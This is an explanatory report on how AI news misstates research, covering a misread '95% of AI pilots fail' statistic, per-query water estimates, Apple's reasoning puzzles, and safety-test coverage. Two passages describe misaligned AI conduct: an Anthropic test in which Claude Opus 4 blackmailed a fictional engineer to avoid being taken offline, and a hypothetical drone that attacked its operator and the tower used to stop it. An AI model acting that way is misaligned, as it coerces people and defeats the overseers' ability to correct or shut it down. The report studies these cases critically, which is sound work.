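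None of the content analyses above compared articles with the papers, test results and company records behind them, and there seems to be no large-scale study of AI news that does. Most of the evidence on accuracy is anecdotal. *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020) collects complaints from researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use technology. They described reporters who presented correlations as causes and left out the caveats in findings. Some reporters had called menstrual tracking apps "contraception apps", which could lead readers to rely on them to prevent pregnancy. These examples show what can go wrong, but scientists are more likely to remember an article that annoyed them than accurate ones.

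A score reported as accuracy may measure something else. *Media Reporting of Neuroscience Depends on Timing, Topic and Newspaper Type* gave 1,080 newspaper articles an average accuracy score of 0.27 out of 1, based on four questions about whether the article named the research technique, explained it, cited the scientific journal and mentioned the species. These questions measure how much detail an article gives, so a low score doesn't mean that it contains false statements, and an article could get full marks while misreporting the main finding.

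Health researchers have a better method. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the original research papers and with 668 news stories. This let them see whether an exaggeration first appeared in the press release or in the news. They found that exaggerated news was strongly associated with exaggerated press releases. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise on newer research, looking for advice and causal claims stronger than those in the papers, and for conclusions about humans drawn from studies that were not on humans.

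Researchers could make a similar list for AI news. Coders could check whether a story presents a result on one test as a general ability, presents a company's forecast as a finding, or reports a model's score without the model's name or the date. A fair list would also include errors that understate AI, such as presenting an old failure as a current limit. The health studies looked mainly for exaggeration, so researchers who copied their design exactly would miss these errors.

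*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a manual check of 200 news articles, half of which a detection program had labelled as written by AI and half as written by humans. The researchers found false claims in 41% of the articles labelled as AI-written and 5% of those labelled as human-written. In one article about its own history, a local newspaper said it came out five days a week, when it came out twice a week. The articles were not specifically about AI, so the 5% can't be used as the error rate of AI journalism. That figure also comes from only 100 articles, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

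A study of AI news would do better to count claims than articles, because a long article has more chances to contain a mistake. With 400 independent claims and an error rate of 5%, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. Claims in the same article aren't independent, since a reporter who has misunderstood a test will probably misdescribe it more than once, so a study would need more than 400 to be that precise. Comparing newspapers would take many more, and the sample would have to include paywalled articles.

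Coders would have to understand AI to judge whether a claim is accurate. A graduate student can learn to recognise a positive article in an afternoon, but noticing that a sentence about agents "working alone for two hours" is wrong requires knowing what METR's time horizon measures. At least two coders should judge each claim independently, without seeing which newspaper printed it. They should compare it with what was known on the day of publication, so that a reporter isn't blamed for missing a model that came out a week later. Predictions need a separate score once the date they refer to has passed.

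The results should report overstatements and understatements separately. If a newspaper made 20 claims that overstated AI and 20 that understated it, averaging the errors could make its coverage look balanced even though 40 claims were wrong.

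## How the claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail spread

In August 2025, business news sites reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, according to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A pilot is a small trial that a company runs before deciding whether to adopt a tool. Nobody seems to have checked a large sample of AI news against its sources, but this claim can be checked. The 95% figure is a misreading of a chart, and the people who drew the chart made the mistake before any journalist did.

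### What the researchers counted

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) published the figure in *The GenAI Divide*, a 26-page report from Project NANDA, a group that started at MIT and develops technical standards for AI agents. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They called their findings preliminary. The only reviewer they named, Pradyumna Chari, is also one of the four authors.

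The main chart in "The GenAI Divide" separates general-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT and Copilot, from custom tools that a company builds or buys for one task, such as analysing contracts.

| Stage reached | General-purpose language models | Custom tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% of organisations | 60% of organisations |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

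The report defines success in two ways. Beside the chart, a custom tool counts as successful if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets, and the researchers assessed returns six months after the pilot. A tool that saves each clerk ten minutes a day might meet the second definition but not the first. Challapally and colleagues conceded that the six-month period may be too short and could understate success. They also reported that large companies took nine months or longer to move from pilot to full implementation.

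### A quarter of about ten firms

Of every 100 organisations in the chart, 60 had looked into custom tools, 20 had run a pilot and five had succeeded. The failure rate is 95% only if the 80 that never ran a pilot count as failures. Of the 20 that did run one, a quarter succeeded.

Challapally and colleagues did this division properly for chatbots. They reported a success rate of about 83%, close to the 80% from the chart's rounded numbers (40 divided by 50), so they must have divided by the number of organisations that had run a pilot. For custom tools, they divided by all organisations. The comparison therefore appears to be 83% against 5%, but dividing by organisations that had run a pilot in both cases gives about 80% against 25%.

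Raynovich complained in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* that readers could not tell whether each percentage was a share of the whole sample or of the previous stage. The 83% figure settles this, because only shares of the whole sample give a number close to it.

A quarter is a better reading of the chart than 5%, but it is not a solid number either. The researchers described these figures as "directionally accurate" and based on individual interviews, so the sample was probably the 52 organisations at most. Five per cent of 52 is 2.6, which means two or three firms, and 20% is about ten. The table shows how much uncertainty that leaves. (The 95% in "95% confidence interval" is a statistical convention and has nothing to do with the claim.)

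| Successful organisations | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of all 52 | 4% | 0.5% to 13% |
| 3 of all 52 | 6% | 1% to 16% |
| 2 of the 10 that ran a pilot | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of the 10 that ran a pilot | 30% | 7% to 65% |

If one executive had judged one tool differently, the result would have moved to another row. The intervals also assume a random sample, but the sample was not random. Challapally and colleagues warned that organisations willing to discuss their AI projects may differ from those that refused.

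A more basic problem is that the chart counts organisations, while the headlines were about pilots. A bank with one successful pilot and nine failures would presumably appear in the chart as a success. If ten firms had run six pilots each and three of the 60 had succeeded, 95% of pilots would have failed. If each firm had run only one pilot, the same three successes would mean a failure rate of 70%. The interviewers asked executives how many pilots they had launched since January 2024 and how many of those were now in use at scale. The report doesn't include their answers, which would have given the failure rate of pilots directly.

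### The authors' own 95%

Journalists did not invent the 95%. Challapally and colleagues used it, or the matching 5%, for several different things:

| Claim in the report | What the percentage is a share of |
|---|---|
| "95% of organizations are getting zero return" | All organisations |
| 5% of "integrated AI pilots" are extracting millions in value | Pilots |
| 5% of custom tools reach production | Tools |
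| "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions" | Unclear |

The chart supports none of these. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, pointed out in August 2025 that the first claim doesn't follow even for the organisations that failed, because a tool can fall short of a "marked and sustained" effect and still produce some return. The interviews included a question about whether the organisation had seen a measurable return from any generative AI. If 95% had said no, that would be some evidence for the claim, but these answers are missing too. Werbach called on Project NANDA to release its data or retract the report.

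Another pair of numbers is inconsistent with the 95%. Challapally and colleagues wrote that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools that companies built themselves. The overall rate would then be between 33% and 67%, far above 5% and also above 25%. A nearby table gives 66% and 33% under the heading "% of Deployments", so Challapally and colleagues may have mistaken each group's share of the successful deployments for its success rate. A two-to-one split among three successes would give those percentages, and the chart implies about three successful firms, though that may be a coincidence.

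### What Fortune changed

Fortune published its story early on Monday, August 18, 2025, in a newsletter for finance chiefs. The headline of Estrada (2025), *MIT report*, continued "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". This was a fair rendering of what the authors had claimed. But several details in the story don't match the report:

| Detail | Report | Fortune |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 52 | 150 |
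| Survey responses | 153 senior leaders | 350 employees |
| What the successful 5% achieved | A marked effect on productivity or profit, or "millions in value" | "Rapid revenue acceleration" |
| Success of tools built in-house, compared with bought ones | Half as often | One-third as often |

Estrada had interviewed Challapally, the lead author, so the larger sample sizes may have come from him or from another version of the report. Neither Fortune nor the authors seem to have explained them. Three days later, Fortune's AI editor repeated both sample sizes and the "one-third" in Kahn (2025), *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*. In late June 2026, Estrada's story still had the larger numbers and no correction.

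These errors made the research look stronger than it was, but they did not produce the 95% figure. A survey of 350 employees would have led to the same false headline if someone had divided by the wrong total.

Below the headline, Estrada also included much of the context that later versions left out: the authors did not blame the quality of AI models, ChatGPT worked well for individuals, and employees were widely using chatbots without permission.

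### From custom tools to all of AI

The 5% figure covered only custom tools. Results were much better for ordinary chatbots. Workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, though only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. Fortune (2025) led with this finding in a second story on August 19, but it never became as well known as the 95% claim.

Other outlets shortened the claim further. Raynovich collected headlines from Forbes, which began "95% of Enterprise AI Fails", and Inc., which reported that 95% of "AI Pilots" were failing. Both had dropped the word "generative". Sanders, who also gathered headlines, thinks the story ended up as "95% of AI fails" and unfairly damaged the reputation of machine learning and automation. Dropping the word conflated generative AI with other kinds, so a finance director could now cite MIT against buying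 fraud detection software, which the researchers had not studied.

Sanders complains that none of the headlines matched the report's findings. They didn't match its chart, but Axios's headline about "zero returns for 95% of companies" matched the first sentence of the executive summary almost exactly. A conscientious reporter who read only the summary would have made the same mistake, because catching it required reading the chart on page 6 and dividing five by 20.

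Many reporters may not have had access to page 6. The Stack reported that MIT quickly put the document behind a Google form with the question "What is your specific interest?", and Raynovich encountered the form too. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quoted from the text on August 19, so some journalists did get a copy. An outlet that couldn't get one could have asked Fortune or the authors for it, or waited.

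### Did the report move the stock market?

On Tuesday, August 19, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 1.4%, its biggest one-day drop in three weeks. The chipmaker Nvidia fell 3.5% and the software company Palantir fell 9.4% (Fortune, 2025). Nolan (2025) wrote in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI* that the report "appeared" to have partly sparked the selling.

Investors had other reasons to sell that week. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just said investors were overexcited about AI. Citron Research had renewed its argument that Palantir was overpriced, according to Particle.news' *AI Stocks Slide Again as Palantir Leads Declines and Fed Focus Intensifies*. Traders were also waiting for a Friday speech by the head of the US central bank, Tairov reported, and a strategist at Interactive Brokers was not surprised by the fall because so many people had bought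 these shares. A strategist at the bank UBS called the NANDA study one possible contributor, but Value the Markets' *Wall Street falls as Nvidia, Palantir and other AI stars keep sinking* suggested the larger factor might be that prices had risen too far, too fast.

The timing is weak evidence about whether Fortune's story caused the fall in share prices. The story came out before trading opened on Monday, and the big fall came on Tuesday. If the story alone had alarmed investors, some should have sold on Monday, but the claim was still spreading and many people may have heard it a day late. Palantir's much larger loss fits Citron's criticism of the company better than a general loss of faith in generative AI.

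Kahn noticed that similar findings had not hurt share prices before. In 2023, for example, the consulting firm Capgemini found that 88% of AI pilots failed to reach production. Kahn concluded that investors were already looking for an excuse to sell, which is plausible but hard to test. It is reasonable to guess that the MIT study helped cause the fall, but the market reports did not show that it did, or how large its effect was in dollars.

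### What the authors had to gain

Challapally and colleagues blamed failed projects on a "learning gap", meaning that most tools don't remember feedback or adapt to a company's way of working. To fix this, they proposed agents with memory, which they advised companies to buy instead of build. They listed NANDA's own technology and two other standards for connecting agents as part of the infrastructure that companies would need, and warned that the time to act was running out.

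Kahn told Fortune's readers about this incentive three days after the first story, but saw no sign that NANDA had skewed its results. In *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, a copy of his post, Werbach guessed that the writers were doing their best but didn't fully appreciate academic standards. The podcast blurb for 80,000 Hours' *'95% of AI Pilots Fail'* (2026), however, says the figure was wrong and "not by accident either".

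A gloomy number about existing tools suited people working on the next kind, but that incentive isn't evidence of an intent to mislead. Dividing by the wrong total is an easy mistake, and many journalists with nothing to sell repeated it. *The GenAI Divide* also openly names NANDA on its cover and describes what NANDA builds in its appendix, though it never presents the connection as a conflict of interest.

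The claim probably spread more because of MIT's name than because of any argument in the report. In December 2025 Kimberly Allen, MIT's executive director of media relations, confirmed that MIT investigators had taken part but described the result as "unpublished, non-peer-reviewed work". The four authors do not seem to have answered their critics in public.

### Is the claim "100% wrong"?

The best-known critique is by Robert Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and is especially concerned about the risks of advanced AI. Wiblin (2026) went through the arithmetic of the 60%, 20% and 5% figures, the small sample and the authors' interests, and called the claim that 95% of pilots fail "100% wrong".

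Wiblin is right that the chart doesn't show that 95% of pilots fail, but the claim is unsupported rather than wrong. The report can't show what share of pilots succeed because it doesn't give the number of pilots per firm, and with two successes among ten firms, even a true success rate of 5% would be within the margin of error. That lack of support was reason enough to keep the number out of a headline.

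Some of Wiblin's corrections go too far. He says that a quarter of custom applications "rapidly turn a profit", but a gain in productivity also counted as success, so some of the two or three successful firms may have made no extra profit. He also says that a tool had to have a marked and sustained effect within six months, which combines the report's two definitions of success. The definition beside the chart has no deadline.

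Wiblin wrote in his summary that more than 90% of *staff* regularly use tools like ChatGPT. In the report's text, the 90% is the share of *companies* where workers did so. A company with 1,000 employees could count towards the 90% even if only one of them used the tools regularly. Wiblin had some excuse, because the report's chart labels the same number "Employees who use LLMs regularly".

Wiblin says pilots stalled mainly because organisations were unwilling to adopt new tools, not because the pilots were going badly. Respondents did rate that unwillingness as the most frequent obstacle, but worries about output quality came second, and people may be unwilling to adopt a tool because it is bad. He also says the report wasn't publicly available when the story spread. It was hard to get, but Virtualization Review was quoting it a day after Fortune's story.

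Critics of the report can also rely on weak evidence. Raynovich argued that 95% of companies can't be failing, because a database of more than 130 case studies shows large firms that gained from AI. But those firms could all belong to the successful 5%, and Raynovich admitted that the database over-represents successes.

A Wharton (2025) survey from the same summer found almost the reverse of the NANDA headline. It questioned about 800 people in the United States online in June and July, and 75% of enterprises reported a positive return on generative AI, according to Romero (2025) in *Why You Can’t Trust Most AI Studies*. The two results conflict less than their headlines do, because a manager who thinks a tool has more or less paid for itself can truthfully report a positive return without having seen a "marked and sustained" effect. The survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues soon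 gave journalists a far better source for the claim that AI had not yet changed much at most firms.

### Still in circulation in late 2026

A year later, websites were still reporting the number as news. In July, James (2026), in *An MIT study found 95 percent of corporate generative AI pilots delivered*, reported on the website Space Daily that nearly all corporate generative AI pilots had brought companies nothing they could measure. Three days later, the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported the same finding in *Дослідження MIT виявило неочікувану сторону ШІ* (2026), though with the correct number of interviews. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time*, repeated it on November 2. These sites are fairly small, so they don't show how common the claim still was in large newspapers. Zava (2026), in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up*,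 expected the claim to keep influencing company budget meetings.

Research papers have also repeated the figure and added mistakes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) cites the MIT report for the claims that 95% of generative AI implementations fail "to meet production expectations" and that 42% of companies abandoned most of their AI initiatives in 2025. The 42% figure is not in the report. Kahn had mentioned the MIT finding alongside a figure from the research firm S&P Global, that 42% of pilots were abandoned, so writers quoting the two together may have started attributing both to MIT.

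In October 2026, *AI Agent Pilots Fail on Data Integration* (Blake, 2026) repeated the 95% figure. Together, the headline and the figure present 95% as the failure rate for agents, the technology that Challapally and colleagues had recommended as the solution. Their interviews had ended in June 2025, several months before coding agents became reliable enough for programmers' daily work. Even a perfect survey from that period would be a poor guide to what a company could do with agents in October 2026.

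A newer statistic may also be getting distorted as it spreads. In September 2026, the Pakistani newspaper The News International reported on a Deloitte poll of more than 3,000 executives under the headline *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026). Blake's November article describes the 25% from the same Deloitte report as a share of organisations, not pilots.

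## Test results and resource figures that were misreported

The claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail came from dividing by the wrong total. In four other well-known errors, journalists retold a hypothetical as an event, left out the conditions of a safety test, repeated bad figures for water use, and treated a study of puzzles as proof that AI can't reason. The last error made AI seem less capable than it was.

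These four cases show how AI news can go wrong, but they can't show how common mistakes are or whether journalists overstate AI more often than they understate it. They are on record because somebody noticed them and wrote about them, which is more likely when a story is famous or a number is absurd. Measuring the error rate would require counting accurate stories too.

### The drone simulation that never took place

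Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a 2023 Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London on the future of air combat. The society published highlights of the summit, and on June 1 Willison (2023) quoted the passage about Hamilton's talk. It described a "simulated test" in which a drone had the job of destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, while a human operator made the final decision on each strike. According to the passage, training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so it attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. When it then lost points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

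No such simulation had taken place. An Air Force spokesperson told reporters on June 2 that it "was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" (Air Force Times, 2023). The society added a notice the same day saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the idea came from outside the military (quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*).

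The thought experiment illustrates a real design problem. If a program earns points only for destroying missile sites, anyone who forbids a strike lowers its score, and the highest-scoring plan may be to get rid of that person. Hamilton maintained that this could happen, but the thought experiment shows only that the scoring rule would reward an attack on that person. A simulation would have been much stronger evidence, because it would have shown an actual program finding and using the loophole.

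This error was in the society's own account, so a reporter could quote the society accurately and still spread a false story. Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* points out that the society had also headed the passage "Is Skynet here already?", after the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the "Terminator" films. A call to the Air Force would probably have prevented the false reports, since it denied the story within about a day of Willison's post.

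The correction spread quickly, but it didn't replace the original story. Tuquero (2023) reports in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* that an Instagram video was still claiming on the day of the denial that a drone "had a mind of its own". The headline of The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* now ends with "Was A 'Thought Experiment'", but the article's opening sentence still reports a simulated test, and its URL still contains "went full terminator".

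### A blackmail test in an invented company

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document about the model's abilities and the company's safety tests. Willison quotes from the section "Opportunistic blackmail", which describes one of these tests. Anthropic's staff asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to invented emails. Some suggested that the company would soon take the model offline, and others revealed that the engineer responsible for this decision was having an affair. Staff then prompted the model to consider its next steps. According to the card, as quoted by Quartz, the model would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer". The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that it did so in 84% of test runs, even when the emails said that its replacement would have similar values.

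Several outlets left out or changed these conditions. PC Gamer ran the headline "Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail in '84% of rollouts'", without explaining what a rollout is or what happened in it. A rollout is one run of the test, so the 84% applies only to a scenario that Anthropic designed to make blackmail tempting. It doesn't measure how often Claude resorts to blackmail in ordinary use.

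IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* said the model threatened "engineers who tried to deactivate it", although the only engineer was a character in the emails. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) made clear that the emails were fictional but said they were about the model's "creators". The company in the test was invented, so the emails were not about Anthropic. Axios chose its headline well, though, because the test demonstrated an ability.

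Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" the day after the model's release. It also said the model had been "denied ethical options", which isn't quite right. The model could have let the replacement go ahead, and it did not resort to blackmail in 16% of the runs behind the headline figure.

The fictional company is also not a good reason to dismiss the result. Anthropic's staff supplied the affair and the threat of replacement, but the model connected them and wrote the blackmail message. An assistant with access to a real company's email would have the same means. The test can't show how often this would happen, because nobody knows how often a real assistant would face such a situation.

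The system card had included the test conditions from the start, and most of the stories mentioned them somewhere below the headline, so there was no correction to spread. Aengus Lynch, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote separately on X that "we see blackmail across all frontier models". Readers who saw only headlines about Claude could easily have concluded that other companies' models were safer, when Anthropic had only published more about its own.

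### Water and electricity per chatbot query

Published figures for the water behind one chatbot answer range from about a quarter of a millilitre to more than half a litre. The water evaporates in two places. Many data centres use it for cooling, and many of the power plants that supply them use it to generate electricity. Researchers usually estimate the total as follows:

water per answer = energy per answer × (cooling water per unit of energy + power plant water per unit of energy)

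In 2023 Pengfei Li, Shaolei Ren and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Riverside, estimated that GPT-3 used a 500 mL bottle of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses, or 10 to 50 mL each. In September 2024 *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, a Washington Post article by Verma and Tan, reported a new calculation by Ren that the newer GPT-4 used 519 mL to write a 100-word email.

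The jump came from the energy figure. Masley notes in *I might have found the specific way* that the Post assumed 140 watt-hours (Wh) per email, compared with about 4 Wh per response in the earlier study. Masley's figures for an average US data centre come to 0.55 mL of cooling water and 3.14 mL of power plant water per Wh, or 3.69 mL in total. At that rate, 140 Wh uses 517 mL, almost exactly the Post's number. Only 77 mL of this would evaporate at the data centre.

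The assumption that one email used 140 Wh is very hard to believe. A server like those that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so the email would have occupied the whole machine for 50 seconds, but such machines handle many requests at once. Ren never published his method. Masley suspects that Ren scaled up a figure for a smaller model in proportion to total size, although GPT-4 reportedly uses only about 280 billion of its 1.8 trillion weights for each piece of text. Masley multiplies this suspected error by several others and concludes that the figure was 50 to 250 times too high. That range is a guess, because it relies on a leak about GPT-4 and a podcast interview with Ren, and Masley admits that the errors may overlap.

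Google published the closest thing to a correction in August 2025. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) used records from the company's own machines instead of an estimate, and found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.26 mL of water. The electricity figure includes idle machines and cooling. The water figure excludes water used by power plants, and neither figure includes training.

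| What the figure describes | Energy | Water | Includes power plant water? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 response (2023 estimate) | about 4 Wh | 10–50 mL | Yes |
| 100-word email by GPT-4 (2024 estimate) | 140 Wh | 519 mL | Yes |
| "Average" ChatGPT query, according to Sam Altman (June 2025) | 0.34 Wh | 0.3 mL | Not stated |
| 400-token answer from Mistral's chatbot (July 2025) | Not given | 45 mL | Yes |
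| Median Gemini text prompt (May 2025, measured) | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 mL | No |
| The same prompt with US-average power plant water added | 0.24 Wh | about 1 mL | Yes |

The Post's figure is about 2,000 times Google's. The difference in energy accounts for a factor of about 580. The remaining factor of 3.4 arises because the Post counted more water per watt-hour, mainly because Google left out the water used by power plants. With that water included, a 519 mL bottle would cover roughly 500 Gemini prompts.

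Some of that gap may reflect real progress. Elsworth and colleagues also report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. If ChatGPT used a similar amount then, the Post's figure of 140 Wh was about 18 times too high. That error would still be huge, but much smaller than Masley estimated.

Google's figure is also easy to misuse. CBS News set it beside Altman's, but Elsworth and colleagues say that nobody can compare Altman's number with others because he didn't explain what it included. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, points out that Mistral counted indirect water use and Google did not. Excluding indirect water use would reduce the total in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) from 15.9 million litres to zero, because the study attributes all of that water to power plants and the data centre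 loses none to evaporative cooling.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving out power plants. Jonathan Koomey, a computing researcher, told Wired that other industries' water footprints don't usually include them (republished in Undark, 2025). Either choice is defensible if the reporter states it. Masley is less careful when he says that a corrected GPT-4 email would use 0.301 mL in the data centre and that this is remarkably close to Google's 0.26 mL. His figure relies on the low end of his own energy range, and at the high end the same email would use about 1.4 mL.

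The bottle-of-water claim has stayed in circulation longer than any of these numbers. TechRepublic published *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* (Crouse, 2024) within two days of the Post's story, Fortune repeated the 519 mL figure, and Masley found the claim in Newsweek as late as February 2026. The older estimate is still being repeated too. In September 2026, *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), a research paper about AI's water use, gave 500 mL for 10 to 50 "AI responses" without saying that the estimate was for GPT-3.

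Google's measurement will also become outdated. It describes a text prompt in May 2025, but an agent may call a model hundreds of times for one task. At Google's rate, 500 calls would use 130 mL of water for cooling alone, and an agent's calls may be longer than a typical prompt.

### A town's water in the wrong unit

A different mistake about water appeared in "Empire of AI", a 2025 book about OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao. Hao wrote that Google's proposed data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as its roughly 88,000 residents. Google's filing gave 169 litres per second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. A document from the local water authority put residential use in 2019 at about 5.1 million litres, which makes the ratio 1,045.

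The authority had labelled figures in cubic metres as litres, making them 1,000 times too small. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, noticed the error by calculating water use per person. Five million litres a year among 88,000 people is about 159 mL each per day, less than a can of soda for drinking, cooking and washing. The corrected figure is about 159 litres per person per day.

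Hao replied under the post that the numbers had seemed strange to her too. Before publication, her Chilean collaborator had asked the authority whether it had mixed up the units, but it never answered. They then consulted Chilean journalists and organisations, who supported the figures. This was more checking than most numbers get, but it was no substitute for the division that Masley did.

Hao (2025) published a correction in December 2025, taking full responsibility and crediting Masley. The corrected sentence says the data centre could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos, since it could use 1.045 times as much. Hao also corrected a passage that said AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year worldwide by 2027. That figure was the amount that data centres and power plants would withdraw, most of which returns to its source. The study's estimate for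 consumption, meaning water that evaporates, was about a tenth as large and appeared in the next sentence.

Masley overstated the error in turn. He wrote that Hao was off by a factor of 4,500. The unit error accounts for a factor of 1,000, and the rest comes from his forecast that the data centre would use only about a fifth of its permitted maximum, as another Google site had done. Hao defends using the maximum on the grounds that the sentence uses the word "could" and that companies sometimes ask for larger permits later. Masley also wrote that the data centre is "actually using" 0.22 times as much water as the town, but Google had halted the project without building it.

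This correction spread more widely than most. Wired covered it, Undark republished the story, and Hao sent the new text to her publisher. But the book had been on sale for about six months by the time Masley wrote, and he found that Hao had also made the thousandfold comparison in an interview. People who own the first printing or heard the interview may never see the correction.

### Apple's puzzles and the claim that AI can't reason

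In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini four kinds of puzzle that got gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move, and the shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023.

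Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, about eight or nine disks for DeepSeek-R1. Giving the models a correct procedure to follow didn't help. Near the point of collapse, they also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones.

Some of the press reported this as conclusive. According to 9to5Mac's *Approaching WWDC, Apple researchers dispute claims that AI is capable of reasoning*, Apple's tests showed that the claim of step-by-step reasoning "simply isn't true". MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) concluded that the models rely on "sophisticated pattern matching rather than genuine reasoning". Shojaee and colleagues had raised pattern matching as a question in their introduction, but their puzzles couldn't settle it. The researchers found near-perfect accuracy with five disks, and with ten disks Claude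 typically made its first mistake after about 100 correct moves. A system that gets 100 dependent steps right in a row can do at least some step-by-step reasoning.

The researchers are partly to blame for such headlines because they titled their paper "The Illusion of Thinking." Tech Brew (2025) covered it more carefully, reporting that reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones on easy puzzles and better on medium ones, and that both failed on the hardest.

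A sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of reasoning. If a model gets each move wrong 1% of the time, and one wrong move ruins the solution, its chance of success falls as follows:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation on a version of the puzzle with shuffled labels, so models could not recite a memorised answer. The failures fitted a pattern of small random errors adding up better than a breakdown of reasoning.

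The best-known reply to Apple was weaker. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that models solved the puzzle with 15 disks when asked for a short program instead of a list of 32,767 moves. It said Apple had tested the same models, but of the four it named, Apple had tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Programs for this puzzle are also common enough that a model could have memorised one. Claude wrote part of the reply, and The Decoder later reported that it had never been meant as a genuine rebuttal, though by then many people had shared it as one.

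The reply was right that Apple had marked models as failing at river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version of the paper, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks, but stood by their main findings. They had good grounds for some of these. Critics had argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers, but in the eight-disk Hanoi puzzle the first error came after only about 40 of 255 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found no cut-off answers with up to eight disks. And a small error rate per move can't easily explain why Claude went wrong after about four moves of the river crossing.

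*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system of language models that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, far past the limit reported in the headlines. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system gave each move to a separate model call and repeated the call until one answer led by a set number of votes. If each call is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a four-vote lead cuts the error rate to about one in 96 million per move, which gives about a 99% chance of completing all the moves without an error.

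Fairly small, non-reasoning models were enough for this. Meyerson and colleagues showed that the collapse was not a fixed limit on what language models can do. But they had divided the task into single moves beforehand, so their result isn't evidence that a model can plan a long task by itself.

### How the errors happened

Most of these mistakes fall into four groups, and they did not all make AI look more powerful:

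| Mechanism | Examples | Effect on AI's image |
|---|---|---|
| Lost conditions | The drone story without the word "hypothetical"; 84% without the invented company | More dangerous |
| Wrong denominator or unit | Litres for cubic metres; the 95% failure rate | Thirstier; less useful |
| Old result given as current | GPT-3's water use in a paper from 2026 | Thirstier |
| Verbs that imply intention | A drone with "a mind of its own" | More human |

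The Apple coverage belongs mainly in the first group, since it presented a result about long lists of moves as a result about reasoning in general. Anyone who repeats it today also presents an old result as current. The Washington Post's bottle-of-water claim doesn't fit any of the groups. The reporters consulted a specialist, named him and described the conditions, but his energy figure was wrong. Reporters could have avoided the other errors by reading the source closely, doing a simple division or, for the drone story, calling the Air Force. Avoiding this one required knowing roughly how much electricity a server uses.

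Verbs are the hardest words to judge. "Blackmail" is a fair word for what Claude wrote, because the message threatened to expose someone unless that person did something. But the test did not establish that the model did it because it was afraid of being shut down. Attributing motives to a model can also make AI look worse than it is. Shojaee and colleagues measured "reasoning effort" by the length of a model's chain of thought, and wrote that models "reduce their reasoning effort" as puzzles get harder. A reader could take this to mean that the models gave up, but the researchers had observed only that the models wrote less text.

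## How AI coverage affects lawmakers and policy

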